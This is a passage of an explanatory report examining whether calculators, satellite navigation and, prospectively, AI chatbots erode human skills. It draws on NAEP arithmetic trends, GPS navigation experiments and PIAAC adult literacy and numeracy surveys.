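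In 2004 the agency replaced dated material in the test and began to make allowances for disabled pupils and those still learning English. To keep the scores comparable, it assigned pupils at random to the old version or the new one. Nine-year-olds averaged 241 on the old version and 239 on the new. NCES's *2004 Bridge Study* attributes such differences entirely to pupils whom the old rules would have excluded. Without the comparison, this change in who took the test would have looked like a small decline.

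The rise ended in 2012. Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students* (2026) reports that 13-year-olds had lost 15 points by the latest round, returning to about 270, their 1990 level. NCES's *Explore NAEP Long-Term Trends* reports a fall of 9 points between 2020 and 2023, so about 5 of the 15 were lost before the pandemic. Nine-year-olds have recovered somewhat. NCES's *Scores for 9-year-olds improved in reading and mathematics in 2025* puts their score 4 points above its 2022 level and 4 below its 2020 level, still higher than in the 1970s.

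Calculators are an unlikely cause of a decline that began some thirty years after they reached most homes. Chalkbeat lists the pandemic, smartphones, classroom laptops and weaker accountability laws among the possible causes. Chatbots can't have started the decline, and 13-year-olds' scores did not change significantly between 2023 and 2025, as chatbots spread. The assessment will be little help in detecting any later effect. The California School Boards Association's *The Nation's Report Card details long-term trends in math and reading* says that after federal cuts the next results are not due until 2033, by which time today's nine-year-olds will be leaving school.

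### Arithmetic inside the overall score

An average score across many kinds of questions can rise while one skill declines. Tom Loveless, then at the Brookings Institution, selected the questions in the trend assessment that asked students only to do a calculation, without a calculator. There were 11 for 9-year-olds, 19 for 13-year-olds and 12 for 17-year-olds.

Between 1990 and 1999, the overall score rose by 6 points at age 13 and by 3 at age 17. Over the same years, 13-year-olds' success rates fell from 91.4% to 89.5% on whole numbers and from 56.8% to 54.3% on fractions. Both rates had also fallen in the 1980s. At age 17, success with fractions fell from 75.8% to 55.5%. The exception was percentages, where success rose by 7.9 points at age 13 and by 3.5 at age 17.

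The overall score therefore hid losses, though their size is uncertain. The drop at age 17 is based on only three questions. Pupils had gained 9 points on those questions in the previous decade, and such wide swings suggest that they are a poor sample of the skill. According to the Fordham Institute, NAEP staff objected that an earlier version of Loveless's analysis left out percentages, where pupils were doing better. The 2004 paper includes percentages and confirms that pupils improved on them, but it still shows losses elsewhere.

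Ten of the questions for nine-year-olds provide a rare national measurement of the dependence gap. A random subsample of children could use calculators on these questions, while others answered them with pencil and paper. The percentages below are averages over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

| Year | Without calculator | With calculator | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 52.1% | 80.8% | 28.7 points |
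| 1990 | 59.1% | 82.9% | 23.8 points |
| 1999 | 57.2% | 85.3% | 28.1 points |

Between 1982 and 1999, children became better at arithmetic both with and without calculators. The gap between the two results was about the same in both years, so comparing the gaps alone would miss this improvement. In the 1990s the gap widened by 4.3 points, of which 2.4 came from better results with calculators and 1.9 from worse results without them. The 1.9-point fall may be due to chance, because none of the ten questions showed a significant fall without calculators at the 5% level, whereas eight had shown a significant rise in the 1980s.

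In the 1980s almost every home already had a calculator, yet nine-year-olds got better at arithmetic without one. The losses came after 1989, when the NCTM's standards both cut back written computation and recommended calculators for young children. What schools taught therefore looks like a better explanation than the mere existence of calculators, although the data can't separate the effect of less written practice from that of more calculator use in class. ASCD's *The Arithmetic Gap* (2004), an article in a magazine for educators, reports pupil surveys in which fourth graders who used calculators every day scored lower than those who never did, while the reverse was true of eighth graders. These surveys don't settle the cause, because teachers may have given calculators to the young children who were struggling.

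Calculator use also affected the measured gap between Black and white children. In subtraction without calculators, Black nine-year-olds scored 12.3 points below white nine-year-olds in 1990 and 18.0 points below in 1999. With calculators, the gap narrowed from 13.1 points to 6.3 over the same period. The samples of Black pupils were fairly small, but a government that published only the scores with calculators would have reported a narrowing gap while the gap in unaided skill grew.

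More recent evidence on computation alone is scarce. NCES's *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026) states that 84% of nine-year-olds reached Level 200 in 2025, up from 70% in 1978, and that children at this level can add two-digit numbers. The level is a cut-off on the overall scale, not a separate measure of arithmetic. NCES's *About the NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* explains that specialists based the description of each level on the questions children at that level could answer in 1986. If children had since become worse at adding but better at something else, the percentage could still have risen. The same document lists pencil-and-paper computation among the skills tested but does not mention mental arithmetic, which people are more likely to use when they check a bill.

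### When the test changes with the tool

The United States has a second national mathematics test, the main NAEP, whose content follows the curriculum. It allows calculators on 35% to 40% of the grade 4 questions and has no published score for computation. *The Arithmetic Gap* points out that fourth graders gained 0.69 standard deviations on this test between 1990 and 2003, while nine-year-olds gained only 0.06 on the trend assessment between 1990 and 1999.

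The periods differ, however, which matters because nine-year-olds' trend scores rose by 9 points between 1999 and 2004. From 1990 to 2004, they gained 11 points on the old version of the test, or about 0.33 standard deviations. The main test still shows twice the improvement, but the difference is much smaller than it appeared in the article. It could reflect calculators, new content or teaching that matched the new content.

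Content can also disappear from a test unannounced. Loveless later examined 512 published questions from the main NAEP to see how hard their arithmetic was (Education Week, 2004). Almost all the problem-solving questions used whole numbers rather than fractions, decimals or percentages, according to Brookings. A pupil who couldn't add fractions would therefore have lost few marks.

Such changes can keep a score steady while a skill declines. Suppose a test gives 50 marks for long division and 50 for problems in which pupils have to work out what to calculate. Pupils average 35 on the division and 25 on the problems, a total of 60. Twenty years later the test allows calculators, which make division so easy that the examiners give it only 20 marks and the problems 80. Pupils now average 18 on the division and 42 on the problems, again a total of 60. Their score on the problems has risen slightly,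 from 50% to 52.5%. The total would be the same even if their success at long division without a calculator had fallen from 70% to 30%.

The examiners in this example acted honestly in redefining "mathematics" as choosing the right calculation, which may well be the more useful skill. But the two scores of 60 measure different things, so a chart that joins them with a line fails the condition of measurement invariance. Removing calculators also makes scores from before and after the change incomparable. England removed them from its national tests for 11-year-olds, and a fall in marks at that point would not have meant that children had got worse. Minnesota found a simpler solution in 2004, when it added seven computation questions to its basic skills test and barred calculators from those alone. Scores on a fixed set of questions like that can be compared over decades, even if the rest of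 the test changes.

### Noticing a wrong answer

People who rely on a calculator keep some control over the result if they can tell when it is wrong. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) programmed an on-screen calculator to display false answers to certain problems, to test whether 482 undergraduates at two American universities could tell.

In an experiment with 120 students, one problem was to find the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. The calculator showed 60 instead of 52, and only about one in five students noticed anything wrong, according to *Do you trust your calculator too much* (2019), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. More students caught a bigger error, but 47% showed no suspicion when the calculator gave 114 as the age in 1994 of a woman born in 1945, according to Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors*.

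*Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you*, an article about the study in The Conversation, defends the students by arguing that calculators are almost never wrong, that nobody has time to question every tool, and that people might take more care over a tax return. The first two points are fair, since checking every sum would defeat the purpose of having a calculator. There is some evidence against the third. When the researchers offered an incentive for good performance, students solved more problems correctly but were no more likely to suspect the calculator. This evidence is limited, because a laboratory reward is very different from a tax penalty.

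LaCour and colleagues found that students were more likely to spot the false answers if they had better numeracy or if they met the problem in a concrete setting instead of as bare numbers. The numeracy result fits the idea that checking depends on unaided skill, since people need a rough idea of the right answer to notice a wrong one. It doesn't prove that idea, because numerate students may differ in other ways, such as being more careful. The experiments also can't show a decline across cohorts, because nobody ran them on students who grew up before calculators. Those students might have trusted a printed table of logarithms just as readily.

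### Calculators as a precedent for AI

Classroom experiments with calculators found no average loss of written skill, and nine-year-olds' unaided arithmetic improved in the decade after calculators reached most homes. Children can evidently go on learning a skill after a cheap machine can do it for them. This supports part of the optimistic argument about AI, which is that critics predicted calculators would ruin children's mathematics, mathematics survived, and the same fears about AI are therefore groundless.

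But they did so in schools that kept teaching it. In 1982, most elementary teachers didn't allow calculators in mathematics lessons. The NCTM softened its language on computation in 2000 after mathematicians and parents protested, and California replaced its NCTM-based standards with stricter ones. The critics' warnings may have helped prevent the loss they feared, in which case the good outcome doesn't show that they were wrong to worry. The outcome is evidence that schools could protect a skill when they decided to, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if they hadn't.

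The larger weakness of the comparison is that a chatbot chooses the method as well as doing the calculation. To find the grandmother's age with a calculator, a student has to realise that the problem calls for subtraction and enter the right two numbers. With a chatbot, the student can simply enter the question as written. Hembree found that calculators left pupils' understanding of concepts unchanged, as one would expect when pupils still have to choose the method. There is no reason to assume the same of chatbots.

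Calculators and chatbots also produce different kinds of errors. Unless a calculator has been rigged for an experiment, a wrong answer nearly always comes from pressing the wrong key or choosing the wrong operation, and repeating the sum carefully will expose a mistyped key. A chatbot can make a mistake in its own reasoning and justify it fluently. But it can also explain its steps, which a pocket calculator can't, so a pupil who reads the explanation critically might learn more than one who only copies a number from a display.

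Calculator use was also easy to limit. A teacher could ban calculators for half an hour, and pupils who used them in mathematics still practised reading, writing and argument in every other lesson, whereas AI can do the exercises in all those subjects. The basic calculator performed the same four operations in 1999 as in 1975, so schools had 25 years to work out when to allow it. Chatbots gain new abilities within a school year.

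Few adults have lost any say over their lives because they can't do long division on paper, so even a steep fall in that skill would have been weak evidence of disempowerment. A citizen's influence depends more on being able to judge whether a figure in a loan agreement or a government budget is plausible. The long-term trend assessment has no separate score for that ability. In LaCour and colleagues' experiments, almost half the students accepted an age that was wrong by 65 years.

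## Satellite navigation and the sense of direction

Satellite navigation uses the Global Positioning System (GPS) to locate a phone or car, and a digital map to give turn-by-turn directions. It became common in the 2000s and took over a task that most adults had done for themselves. The United States was already testing children's arithmetic when calculators spread, but nobody kept a comparable record of how well people found their way. Researchers have had to rely on experiments and on comparisons of heavy and light users. These give reasonable evidence about what people learn while a device guides them, but much weaker evidence about lasting loss of navigation skill.

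### Mental maps and learned turns

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) distinguishes two strategies for finding the way without help. One is to learn how landmarks lie in relation to one another and build a mental map. This depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that also supports memory of events. The other is to learn which move to make at which point, such as turning left at the church. This depends on the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits like riding a bicycle.

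Following a memorised series of turns takes little attention, which suits a daily commute, but it only works on a route the traveller already knows. If roadworks close a street, the traveller needs a mental map of the area to work out a detour.

Following turn-by-turn guidance is like following a memorised list of turns, but without having to memorise it. A driver following spoken directions doesn't need to notice landmarks or keep track of which way the car is facing, and so gets little practice in building a mental map. In a brain-imaging study that Dahmani and Bohbot cite, people moving through a filmed environment showed less activity in the hippocampus when they received instructions at each junction than when they chose the way themselves.

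Some uses of navigation apps take away much less practice than others. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) surveyed 249 young adults in California for *How is GPS used?*. Respondents reported using GPS most often for time and traffic estimates, which no mental map could supply, and using it less in places they knew well. Looking over the whole route before setting off is also closer to reading a paper map than to following instructions. Total hours of GPS use are therefore a poor measure of how much practice someone has lost.

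### What people learn on a guided route

The best-known experiment dates from 2008, when Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups of people walk six routes. One group used a GPS device, another used paper maps, and the third walked unaided after an experimenter had led them along each route once. At the end of each route, the walkers estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route's shape. The GPS group did worse at both than the people who had walked the route before. The GPS group also walked further and stopped more often than either other group, although all three were equally successful at reaching their goals.

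In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets which tool, so a poor sense of direction can't be the reason someone uses GPS. But the unaided group had seen each route twice, and the extra walk could explain some of their advantage in pointing and drawing. Map users had no extra walk, so the differences in distance and stops between them and GPS users are easier to interpret. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the researchers suggested that people were unfamiliar with the technology and looked down at the screen instead of around them. The screen was also often too small to show both the walker and the destination. Unfamiliarity, at least, should matter much less now.

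Later experiments have had mixed results. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), the latest meta-analysis of the subject, reviewed 23 studies and pooled 18 of them. Six of the experiments tested what people knew about a place after travelling through it. GPS users knew less in two of these, including Ishikawa's, and there was no difference in another two. In the remaining two, GPS users did better on at least one measure, but in one of those they could use the device during the test.

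Any loss probably occurs because the device chooses the route. In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, people whose tool displayed a route simply followed it, and they remembered the scenes along the way less well than people whose paper map showed no route. All these experiments measure what someone learned about a particular place, usually in a single session. Someone who can't sketch a route they walked with guidance may still be able to learn a new one without it.

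Miola and colleagues pooled three kinds of outcome separately. A negative correlation means that more GPS use goes with worse results.

| Outcome | Correlation with GPS use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Success at finding the way | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |

The correlation of −0.18 with knowledge of the environment is small, accounting for about 3% of the differences between people. It also combines experiments on a single route with surveys of everyday habits. The figure for finding the way does not show that GPS does no harm to that skill, because eight of the nine experiments on it tested people while they were using the device. GPS users did better in six of those eight, but the experiments did not measure how they would have managed without it.

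About 70% of the studies in the review had a moderate or high risk of bias, and only two tested people more than once, one after three months and the other after three years. These two come closest to testing whether GPS use changes a person's ability.

### Heavy users and reverse causation

For the three-year study, Dahmani and Bohbot recruited regular drivers in Montreal aged 19 to 35 and estimated from detailed interviews how many hours each had used GPS in their lifetime. Fifty drivers then navigated two virtual mazes without GPS. One maze had twelve paths leading out from a centre, with landmarks such as pyramids in the distance. Drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Drivers who had learned where a path lay in relation to the pyramids could still find it, but those who had only learned to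 go left on seeing the pyramids would now go wrong.

Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on their first attempt at the rearranged paths (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and afterwards drew less accurate maps (−0.22). Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided intervals, which tested only for harm. None of the correlations with lifetime hours would be significant under the more usual two-sided test, which requires a correlation of about 0.28 in either direction for a sample of 50 people.

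Dahmani and Bohbot invited all the drivers back three years later, but they hadn't planned this from the start, and many drivers had moved away or could not be reached, so only 13 returned. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more in map drawing (correlation −0.52) and on their second attempt at the rearranged paths (−0.68), after adjustment for their earlier scores and GPS experience. Yet GPS use was almost uncorrelated with the change on the first attempt (0.05), which is a more direct test of whether someone has built a mental map, since the second also depends on learning from mistakes. Dahmani and Bohbot warn that the correlations could be spurious with so few people.

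These comparisons are open to reverse causation. People who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS, so heavy users could be worse navigators even if the device had no effect. Following people over time helps a little, but someone whose navigation was already getting worse might respond by using GPS more.

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that this is unlikely, because drivers who used GPS for more hours did not rate their sense of direction any lower. The drivers rated themselves on the Santa Barbara Sense of Direction scale, a questionnaire published in 2002 that asks people how much they agree with 15 statements, such as "I don't have a very good 'mental map' of my environment", on a seven-point scale. The score is the average of their answers. *Wayfinding and path integration deficits detected using a virtual reality mobile app* reports a test–retest correlation of 0.91, so people who take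 it twice get much the same score.

It is less clear how well the scale predicts actual navigation. The same paper concludes from earlier studies that the scale is strongly related to skills such as pointing to landmarks and learning the layout of a new place. But *The relationship between object-based spatial ability and virtual navigation performance*, a study of 78 university students, found that students who did well on a virtual wayfinding task did not necessarily report a strong sense of direction. Among the Montreal drivers, self-ratings did not correlate significantly with any measure from one of the mazes. In the other maze, drivers who rated themselves highly learned the paths faster but did worse once the paths were rearranged.

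This undermines the argument against reverse causation. If the drivers' ratings didn't reflect their ability, the weaker navigators could have used GPS more without rating themselves any lower. The follow-up is too imprecise to help, since the 95% interval for the correlation between GPS hours and change in self-rating runs from −0.92 to 0.98.

Larger samples do show a link between self-rating and dependence. Among 249 people studied by Topete and colleagues, those who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction much lower (−0.56) and were more anxious about finding their way (0.43). Sixty-one of them also learned the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus, and the more dependent ones did worse (−0.34). Topete and colleagues note that their data can't show whether GPS weakens navigation, weak or anxious navigators choose GPS, or both. The link with measured skill isn't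 consistent across studies. Dolan (2024), in *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, reports a study in which reliance on GPS did not appear to affect people's ability to find their way.

### The trial that would settle the cause

Only random assignment can remove reverse causation altogether. Researchers would first test people's unaided navigation, then randomly assign them either to follow turn-by-turn directions on most journeys or to do without them for at least a year. Their phones would record actual use. At the end, everyone would navigate an unfamiliar place without a device. Good and bad navigators would be equally likely to be assigned to either group, so the guidance would have caused any difference at the end.

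Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018), in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, came closest to this design. They asked 17 people to navigate with GPS in smart glasses for at least three hours a week over about three months, while 16 others did not use GPS when walking. Both groups explored a virtual city before and after this period. The researchers found no effect on unaided navigation.

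This is only weak evidence that GPS is harmless. The researchers assigned people to groups by their readiness to wear the glasses, so people who already wore spectacles, for example, went into the control group. A trial of this size is likely to miss any effect smaller than about one standard deviation. Exposure was also low, as participants spent an average of only 15 hours in total walking or cycling with the glasses on and GPS running.

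One result illustrates how a dependence gap can grow without any loss of skill. After three months, the people with the glasses had become better than the control group at pointing back to their starting place when a GPS-like map was on the screen, but there was no significant difference without the map. There were possible signs of weaker connections between the hippocampus and other regions in brain scans of the GPS group, but the researchers had run more than 120 comparisons without correcting for their number and called the results exploratory.

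If the true effect were a fifth of a standard deviation, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Such a trial would be expensive but feasible, though it would only test for deskilling in adults who had already learned to navigate. Testing for non-acquisition would require a trial with teenagers, lasting long enough for the control group to learn navigation skills that the satnav users might not.

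*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) found that older people who relied more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests. It suggests this may be because they formed their skills before GPS was common. If so, most of the harm would fall on people who never had to find their way without GPS, such as today's teenagers, and studies of older adults would miss it.

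### Hundreds of thousands of players, one wave

The largest dataset on unaided navigation comes from Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game designed to establish what normal navigation looks like. Players study a map, then steer a boat from memory to a series of numbered buoys. *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app* found that performance in the game predicts how well people find their way in the real world. More than 4.3 million people played between April 2016 and April 2019, according to *Cultural determinants of the gap between self-estimated navigation ability and wayfinding performance*.

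In *Entropy of city street networks linked to future spatial navigation ability* (2022), Coutrot, Manley and colleagues analysed the results of 397,162 players from 38 countries. People who grew up in cities were on average worse navigators than people who grew up elsewhere. In a later article, *How the environment shapes our ability to navigate*, the team reports that the difference was largest in countries such as the United States and Canada, where many cities have grid plans. The researchers measured how much the directions of a city's streets vary. Chicago, where most streets run in one of two directions, scores very low, and Prague scores much higher. The researchers think people who grew up in grid cities navigate worse because a grid makes fewer demands on a child who is learning to get around.

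A child's sense of direction doesn't determine the street plan of the town, so reverse causation isn't a worry. Families in cities may differ from other families in ways that affect navigation, so the explanation isn't certain. But the difference appeared at all adult ages, which suggests that childhood practice can have effects that last for decades. This makes it more plausible that growing up with GPS could matter too. However, if navigation gets worse from one cohort to the next, the cause could be that more children grew up in cities, rather than GPS.

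Comparing the game's young and old players can't separate the effect of ageing from the effect of growing up with GPS, because everyone played within three years. Suppose that ageing from 20 to 60 lowers a player's score by 20 points and that growing up with GPS lowers it by 5. The 20-year-olds would then beat the 60-year-olds by 15 points. The margin would be the same if ageing lowered scores by 15 points and GPS had no effect. Older players may also score lower because they are slower with the controls. *Separable cognitive and motor decline tracked across adult life-span for goal-directed navigation* treats this motor decline as separate from the decline in navigation itself.

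The same problem affects *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, a 2021 conference poster by He, Protzko and colleagues, described in its subtitle as a "cohort analysis". They surveyed 1,065 adults about GPS use, anxiety and sense of direction, and concluded that the results fit the concern that GPS may be hindering younger adults' development as navigators. But younger adults could report more anxiety because they have had fewer years to explore. The survey also relied on self-ratings.

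### The missing baseline

No population series of unaided navigation scores began before GPS spread. Sea Hero Quest began in 2016, years after GPS became common. A second wave could show changes since then, but the 20-year-olds in the first wave had already spent much of their childhood around GPS. We therefore can't know how much navigation ability, if any, was lost between people who grew up before GPS and people who grew up with it.

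Studies of heavy and light users can't fill the gap. Most of the Montreal drivers used GPS at least once a week, so the study compared frequent users with somewhat less frequent ones. If the spread of GPS had made everyone a slightly worse navigator, by removing the need to give directions or keep a map in the car, the comparison would not show it.

Old questionnaire results look more promising, but they are hard to compare with newer ones. *Improving cognitive mapping by training* cites an average of 4.2 on the Santa Barbara scale among 550 people in four countries, while the young Californians in Topete and colleagues' study averaged 3.9. This difference, about a quarter of a standard deviation, can't be put down to GPS, because the two samples differ in nationality and probably in age, and about two-thirds of the Californians were women. Someone looking for evidence of decline could still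 easily present it as such. Some of the statements also concern reading maps and planning routes, which mean something different to a person who has always had a phone. The scale may therefore fail measurement invariance even when the wording stays the same.

Two other substitutes are records of rescue call-outs and sales of paper maps. Both may well go back before GPS, but neither measures unaided navigation. Call-outs depend on how many people walk in remote places and how easily they can phone for help. A walker who got lost in 1985 and found the road again after dark would not appear in the figures, but the same walker today might ring a rescue team within minutes. GPS also prevents some people from getting lost, so call-outs could fall even while unaided skill was falling. Map sales reflect which tool people buy, and would collapse if everyone switched to phones, even if they could all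 still read a map.

Researchers could repeat some laboratory tests from before GPS with today's students, and this would be worth doing if the original materials survive. However, the samples would be small and unrepresentative, and a real town or campus may have changed since the first test. *Spatial Cognition in the Field* (2026) describes a newer test in which people pointed their phones towards where they thought north was, several times a day for two weeks, and the built-in compass recorded the error. This test is inexpensive enough to suit repeated baseline testing, but no new measure can recover the scores of people who were 20 in 1995.

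As with long division, people can lose navigation skill without losing influence, and GPS increases what many of them can do. In the 2025 study of older drivers, those who used GPS drove more often, and someone who can still drive to a friend's house or a public meeting because of it has gained some independence. Dependence is more dangerous when the device fails or recommends a bad route and nobody can tell. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit of northern Canada, who traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and stars. The direct line on a GPS screen doesn't take into account whether the route is safe, and a breakdown can be fatal for a traveller who can't find the way home without the device.

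## Adult skill surveys and conscript tests that follow birth cohorts

The Survey of Adult Skills recorded how well adults could read and calculate before chatbots, whereas nobody recorded how well whole populations found their way before satellite navigation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs the survey through its Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). The survey can't follow individuals, so it can't show by itself whether people lose skills they don't use. A German study that retested the same adults comes closer to showing this. Many pairs of brothers have taken the Norwegian army's tests, and comparing brothers helps to separate a real change between cohorts from a change in which families the recruits come from.

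### How PIAAC tests adults

About 5,000 people aged 16 to 65 take part in each country. OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes how an interviewer asks them about their education and work, then hands them a tablet with an untimed test. The interviewer stays with them and may help only with technical problems, so it would be hard to consult a chatbot unnoticed, which is unusual for a large test of adults.

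Everyone starts with eight literacy and eight numeracy questions. People who fail these get only basic exercises. The rest go on to harder questions, which the software mostly matches to their level. Scores run from 0 to 500, and each of the middle proficiency levels spans 50 points. In literacy, someone at Level 1 can find a clearly signposted fact on a page, while someone at Level 3 can weigh up several pieces of information by how relevant or credible they are, which is close to what checking a chatbot's answer requires.

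OECD's *PIAAC 1st Cycle Database* dates the first cycle's three rounds to 2011–12, 2014–15 and 2017, with different countries in each. The second cycle took place in 31 countries in 2022–23. Twenty-seven countries and regions took part in both cycles, 21 of them 11 years apart. The survey also tests problem solving, but the OECD changed that part too much to compare results across cycles.

### Following a cohort through two samples

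PIAAC draws a new sample for each round, but a random sample of people aged 25 to 34 in 2012 and another of people aged 35 to 44 in 2023 represent almost the same group, ten years older. Researchers call this a synthetic cohort. The averages in the table below come from the English national report by Wheater, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 (PIAAC)*. The comparison columns cover the OECD countries that took part in the 2011–12 round.

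| Age in 2012, then in 2023 | Literacy, England | Literacy, comparison countries | Numeracy, England | Numeracy, comparison countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34, then 35–44 | 280 → 274 | 284 → 271 | 267 → 273 | 280 → 273 |
| 35–44, then 45–54 | 279 → 262 | 278 → 263 | 269 → 260 | 275 → 266 |
| 45–54, then 55–65 | 271 → 259 | 267 → 248 | 259 → 254 | 266 → 253 |

In England, the cohort in the top row lost 6 points in literacy and gained 6 in numeracy. The 2023 results alone show a larger difference in literacy, with people aged 35 to 44 scoring 274, 11 points below people aged 25 to 34, who scored 285. Six of those points are the older group's own decline since 2012. The other 5 are there because the younger group scored higher than people of the same age did in 2012, when the score was 280.

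The 6-point fall includes any effect of ageing and anything else that lowered everyone's scores between 2012 and 2023. The two groups are also imperfectly matched. The tests were eleven years apart, so the groups' birth years differ by one year, and the second group includes people who moved to England after 2012. OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* corrects for both problems by shifting the age bands and leaving out migrants who arrived less than ten years earlier. On that comparison, literacy in England declined only in the cohorts aged 45 and over in 2023, so the 6-point fall among younger people may not be a real loss.

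Among people aged 55 to 65 in 2023, the decline in scores since the first cycle ranged from undetectable in Denmark, Germany and Sweden to around 40 points in Korea and Poland. The OECD infers that investment in skills can delay the decline. Biology alone is unlikely to explain such large differences between countries, but problems with the data account for some of the differences, especially in Poland.

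### Which scores rose and which fell

Average literacy rose significantly in only two countries, Finland (by 15 points) and Denmark (by 9). It was stable in 14 and fell in 11, with the largest drops in Poland (31 points), Lithuania (28), Korea (23) and New Zealand (21). Numeracy rose in eight countries, was stable in 12 and fell in seven. Finland and Singapore each gained 17 points, while Lithuania lost 22 and Poland 21.

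In most countries, scores did not fall among the youngest adults, where a failure to acquire skills should show up first. Literacy among 16- to 24-year-olds fell in eight countries and rose in three, while among 55- to 65-year-olds it fell in 12. Numeracy among the youngest group rose in ten countries. In England, 16- to 19-year-olds gained 16 points in literacy and 24 in numeracy. England had raised the age for leaving education or training to 18 and required teenagers who missed the expected grade in English or mathematics at 16 to keep studying the subject. School requirements appear to matter a great deal, as with arithmetic in the age of calculators, though the survey can't prove that these rules caused the gains.

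The OECD also found that most of the decline in literacy came from the weakest readers, and that the gap between the top and bottom tenths widened in 17 countries. This finding is less certain than the averages. In the second cycle, the basic exercises counted for the first time towards the scores of people who failed the opening questions. Wheater and colleagues attribute at least part of the wider gap to changes of this kind.

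### A baseline for AI and the wait for the next test

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while interviews in England were under way. They ran from September 2022 to June 2023. A few months with an early chatbot could hardly have changed skills built up over decades, so the falls between the two cycles are not evidence of harm from AI. The second cycle's scores show adults' skills just as chatbots arrived.

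They also show which way scores were already moving. If literacy in Korea drops another 23 points by the next test, the earlier decline may have continued without any contribution from AI. Evidence that AI contributed would have to show that the decline sped up, or that it was concentrated among people who hand over their reading and writing to AI.

The OECD runs the survey every ten years, according to *The Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, which would put the next full cycle in 2032–33. The last results took about 18 months to appear, so the first comparison across the chatbot era might come out in 2034. The OECD has planned another round of the current cycle between 2024 and 2029, but the extra rounds of the first cycle mostly added new countries. The exception was the United States, which tested adults again in 2017. That retest shows that much of the US decline came in the next six years,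 when literacy fell by 12 points and numeracy by 7, as Education Week (2024) reports.

The ten years between PIAAC tests is too long for an early warning. A child who was 12 when chatbots arrived will be about 22 at the next test and may already have a job when the results come out. Skills can also fade within a year or so of disuse, so a worker could lose one in 2025 and PIAAC wouldn't detect it for nine years. A single measurement after 2023 also can't distinguish a sudden fall in 2025 from a slow one over the whole decade. PIAAC could still confirm a loss that other measures had already picked up.

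### Migrants, refusals and tablets

The OECD estimated the effect of population changes between the two cycles by reweighting the 2023 samples to match the earlier mix of ages, sexes and immigrant backgrounds. The correction made little difference in most countries, but it reduced the fall in literacy from 11.9 points to 5.6 in Austria and from 6.7 to 5.0 in France. Neither remaining fall was statistically significant. The reweighting can't account for changes among migrants themselves, such as those in Germany, where recent migrants averaged 248 points in literacy in the first cycle and 203 in the second.

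Rising education creates a composition effect in the opposite direction. In England, literacy fell by 14 points among people who had not completed upper secondary education, by 6 among those who had completed only that level, and by 2 among people with higher qualifications. Yet the national average was stable, largely because more people now had higher qualifications. Only the 14-point fall was statistically significant, and part of it probably occurred because people who would once have been among the stronger members of that group now stay in education.

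Response rates fell after the pandemic. They ranged from 27% in Denmark to 73% in Korea, and England's was 38%, when its organisers had expected 50%. If people who refuse would score 10 points below those who take part, the raw average would be 4 points too high with a 60% response rate and 6 points too high with 40%, so a fall from 60% to 40% would hide 2 points of decline. For the same fall to create a false decline of 20 points, people who refuse would have to score 100 points above those who take part, which is very unlikely. Refusals therefore probably can't explain the steepest falls in scores. They cast more doubt on the gains in Denmark and in Finland, where only 34% took part, although the OECD's own analysis raised only mild concern about either country.

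The switch to tablets is an even weaker explanation. About a quarter of people took the first test on paper and the rest used laptops, whereas in 2023 everyone used a tablet after a short tutorial. A field trial supported treating results from the new format as comparable with earlier ones. If tablets had confused older people, their numeracy scores should have fallen along with their literacy scores, but numeracy among 55- to 65-year-olds rose in eight countries.

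### Interviews that were too short

Low effort is the most serious problem in the countries with the steepest falls. OECD's *Reader's Guide* describes a search for people who finished very quickly, left many questions blank or failed the easy opening questions despite being highly educated and native-born. In six countries, many of these cases came from a few interviewers. The six included Poland, Lithuania and New Zealand, which had three of the four largest falls in literacy. In Poland, the OECD discarded the test answers of 559 people because it distrusted six interviewers. Some had conducted implausibly many interviews in a day, and one had made up seven interviews.

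Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś (2026), in *Did Illiteracy Double in Poland?*, examined the decline in Poland's literacy scores between the two PIAAC cycles. Very rapid answers to literacy questions rose from 0.4% to 6.2%, and unanswered questions from 5.6% to 14.2%, while the share of wrong answers barely changed. Even within the same town or district, average scores varied between interviewers with a standard deviation of 15 to 22 points. Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś regard the decline as a substantive finding, but they can't say how much each cause contributed to it. IBE's national report, *Główne wyniki międzynarodowego badania umiejętności dorosłych PIAAC 2023*, concludes that Poland's scores are probably too low, though corrections would not radically change its ranking.

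Korea's fall is the most credible of the four because the country had the highest response rate and was not among the six with suspicious interviewers. Its older adults declined more than its younger ones, so even there the pattern looks more like adults losing skills than like a generation that never learned to read well.

### Retesting the same adults

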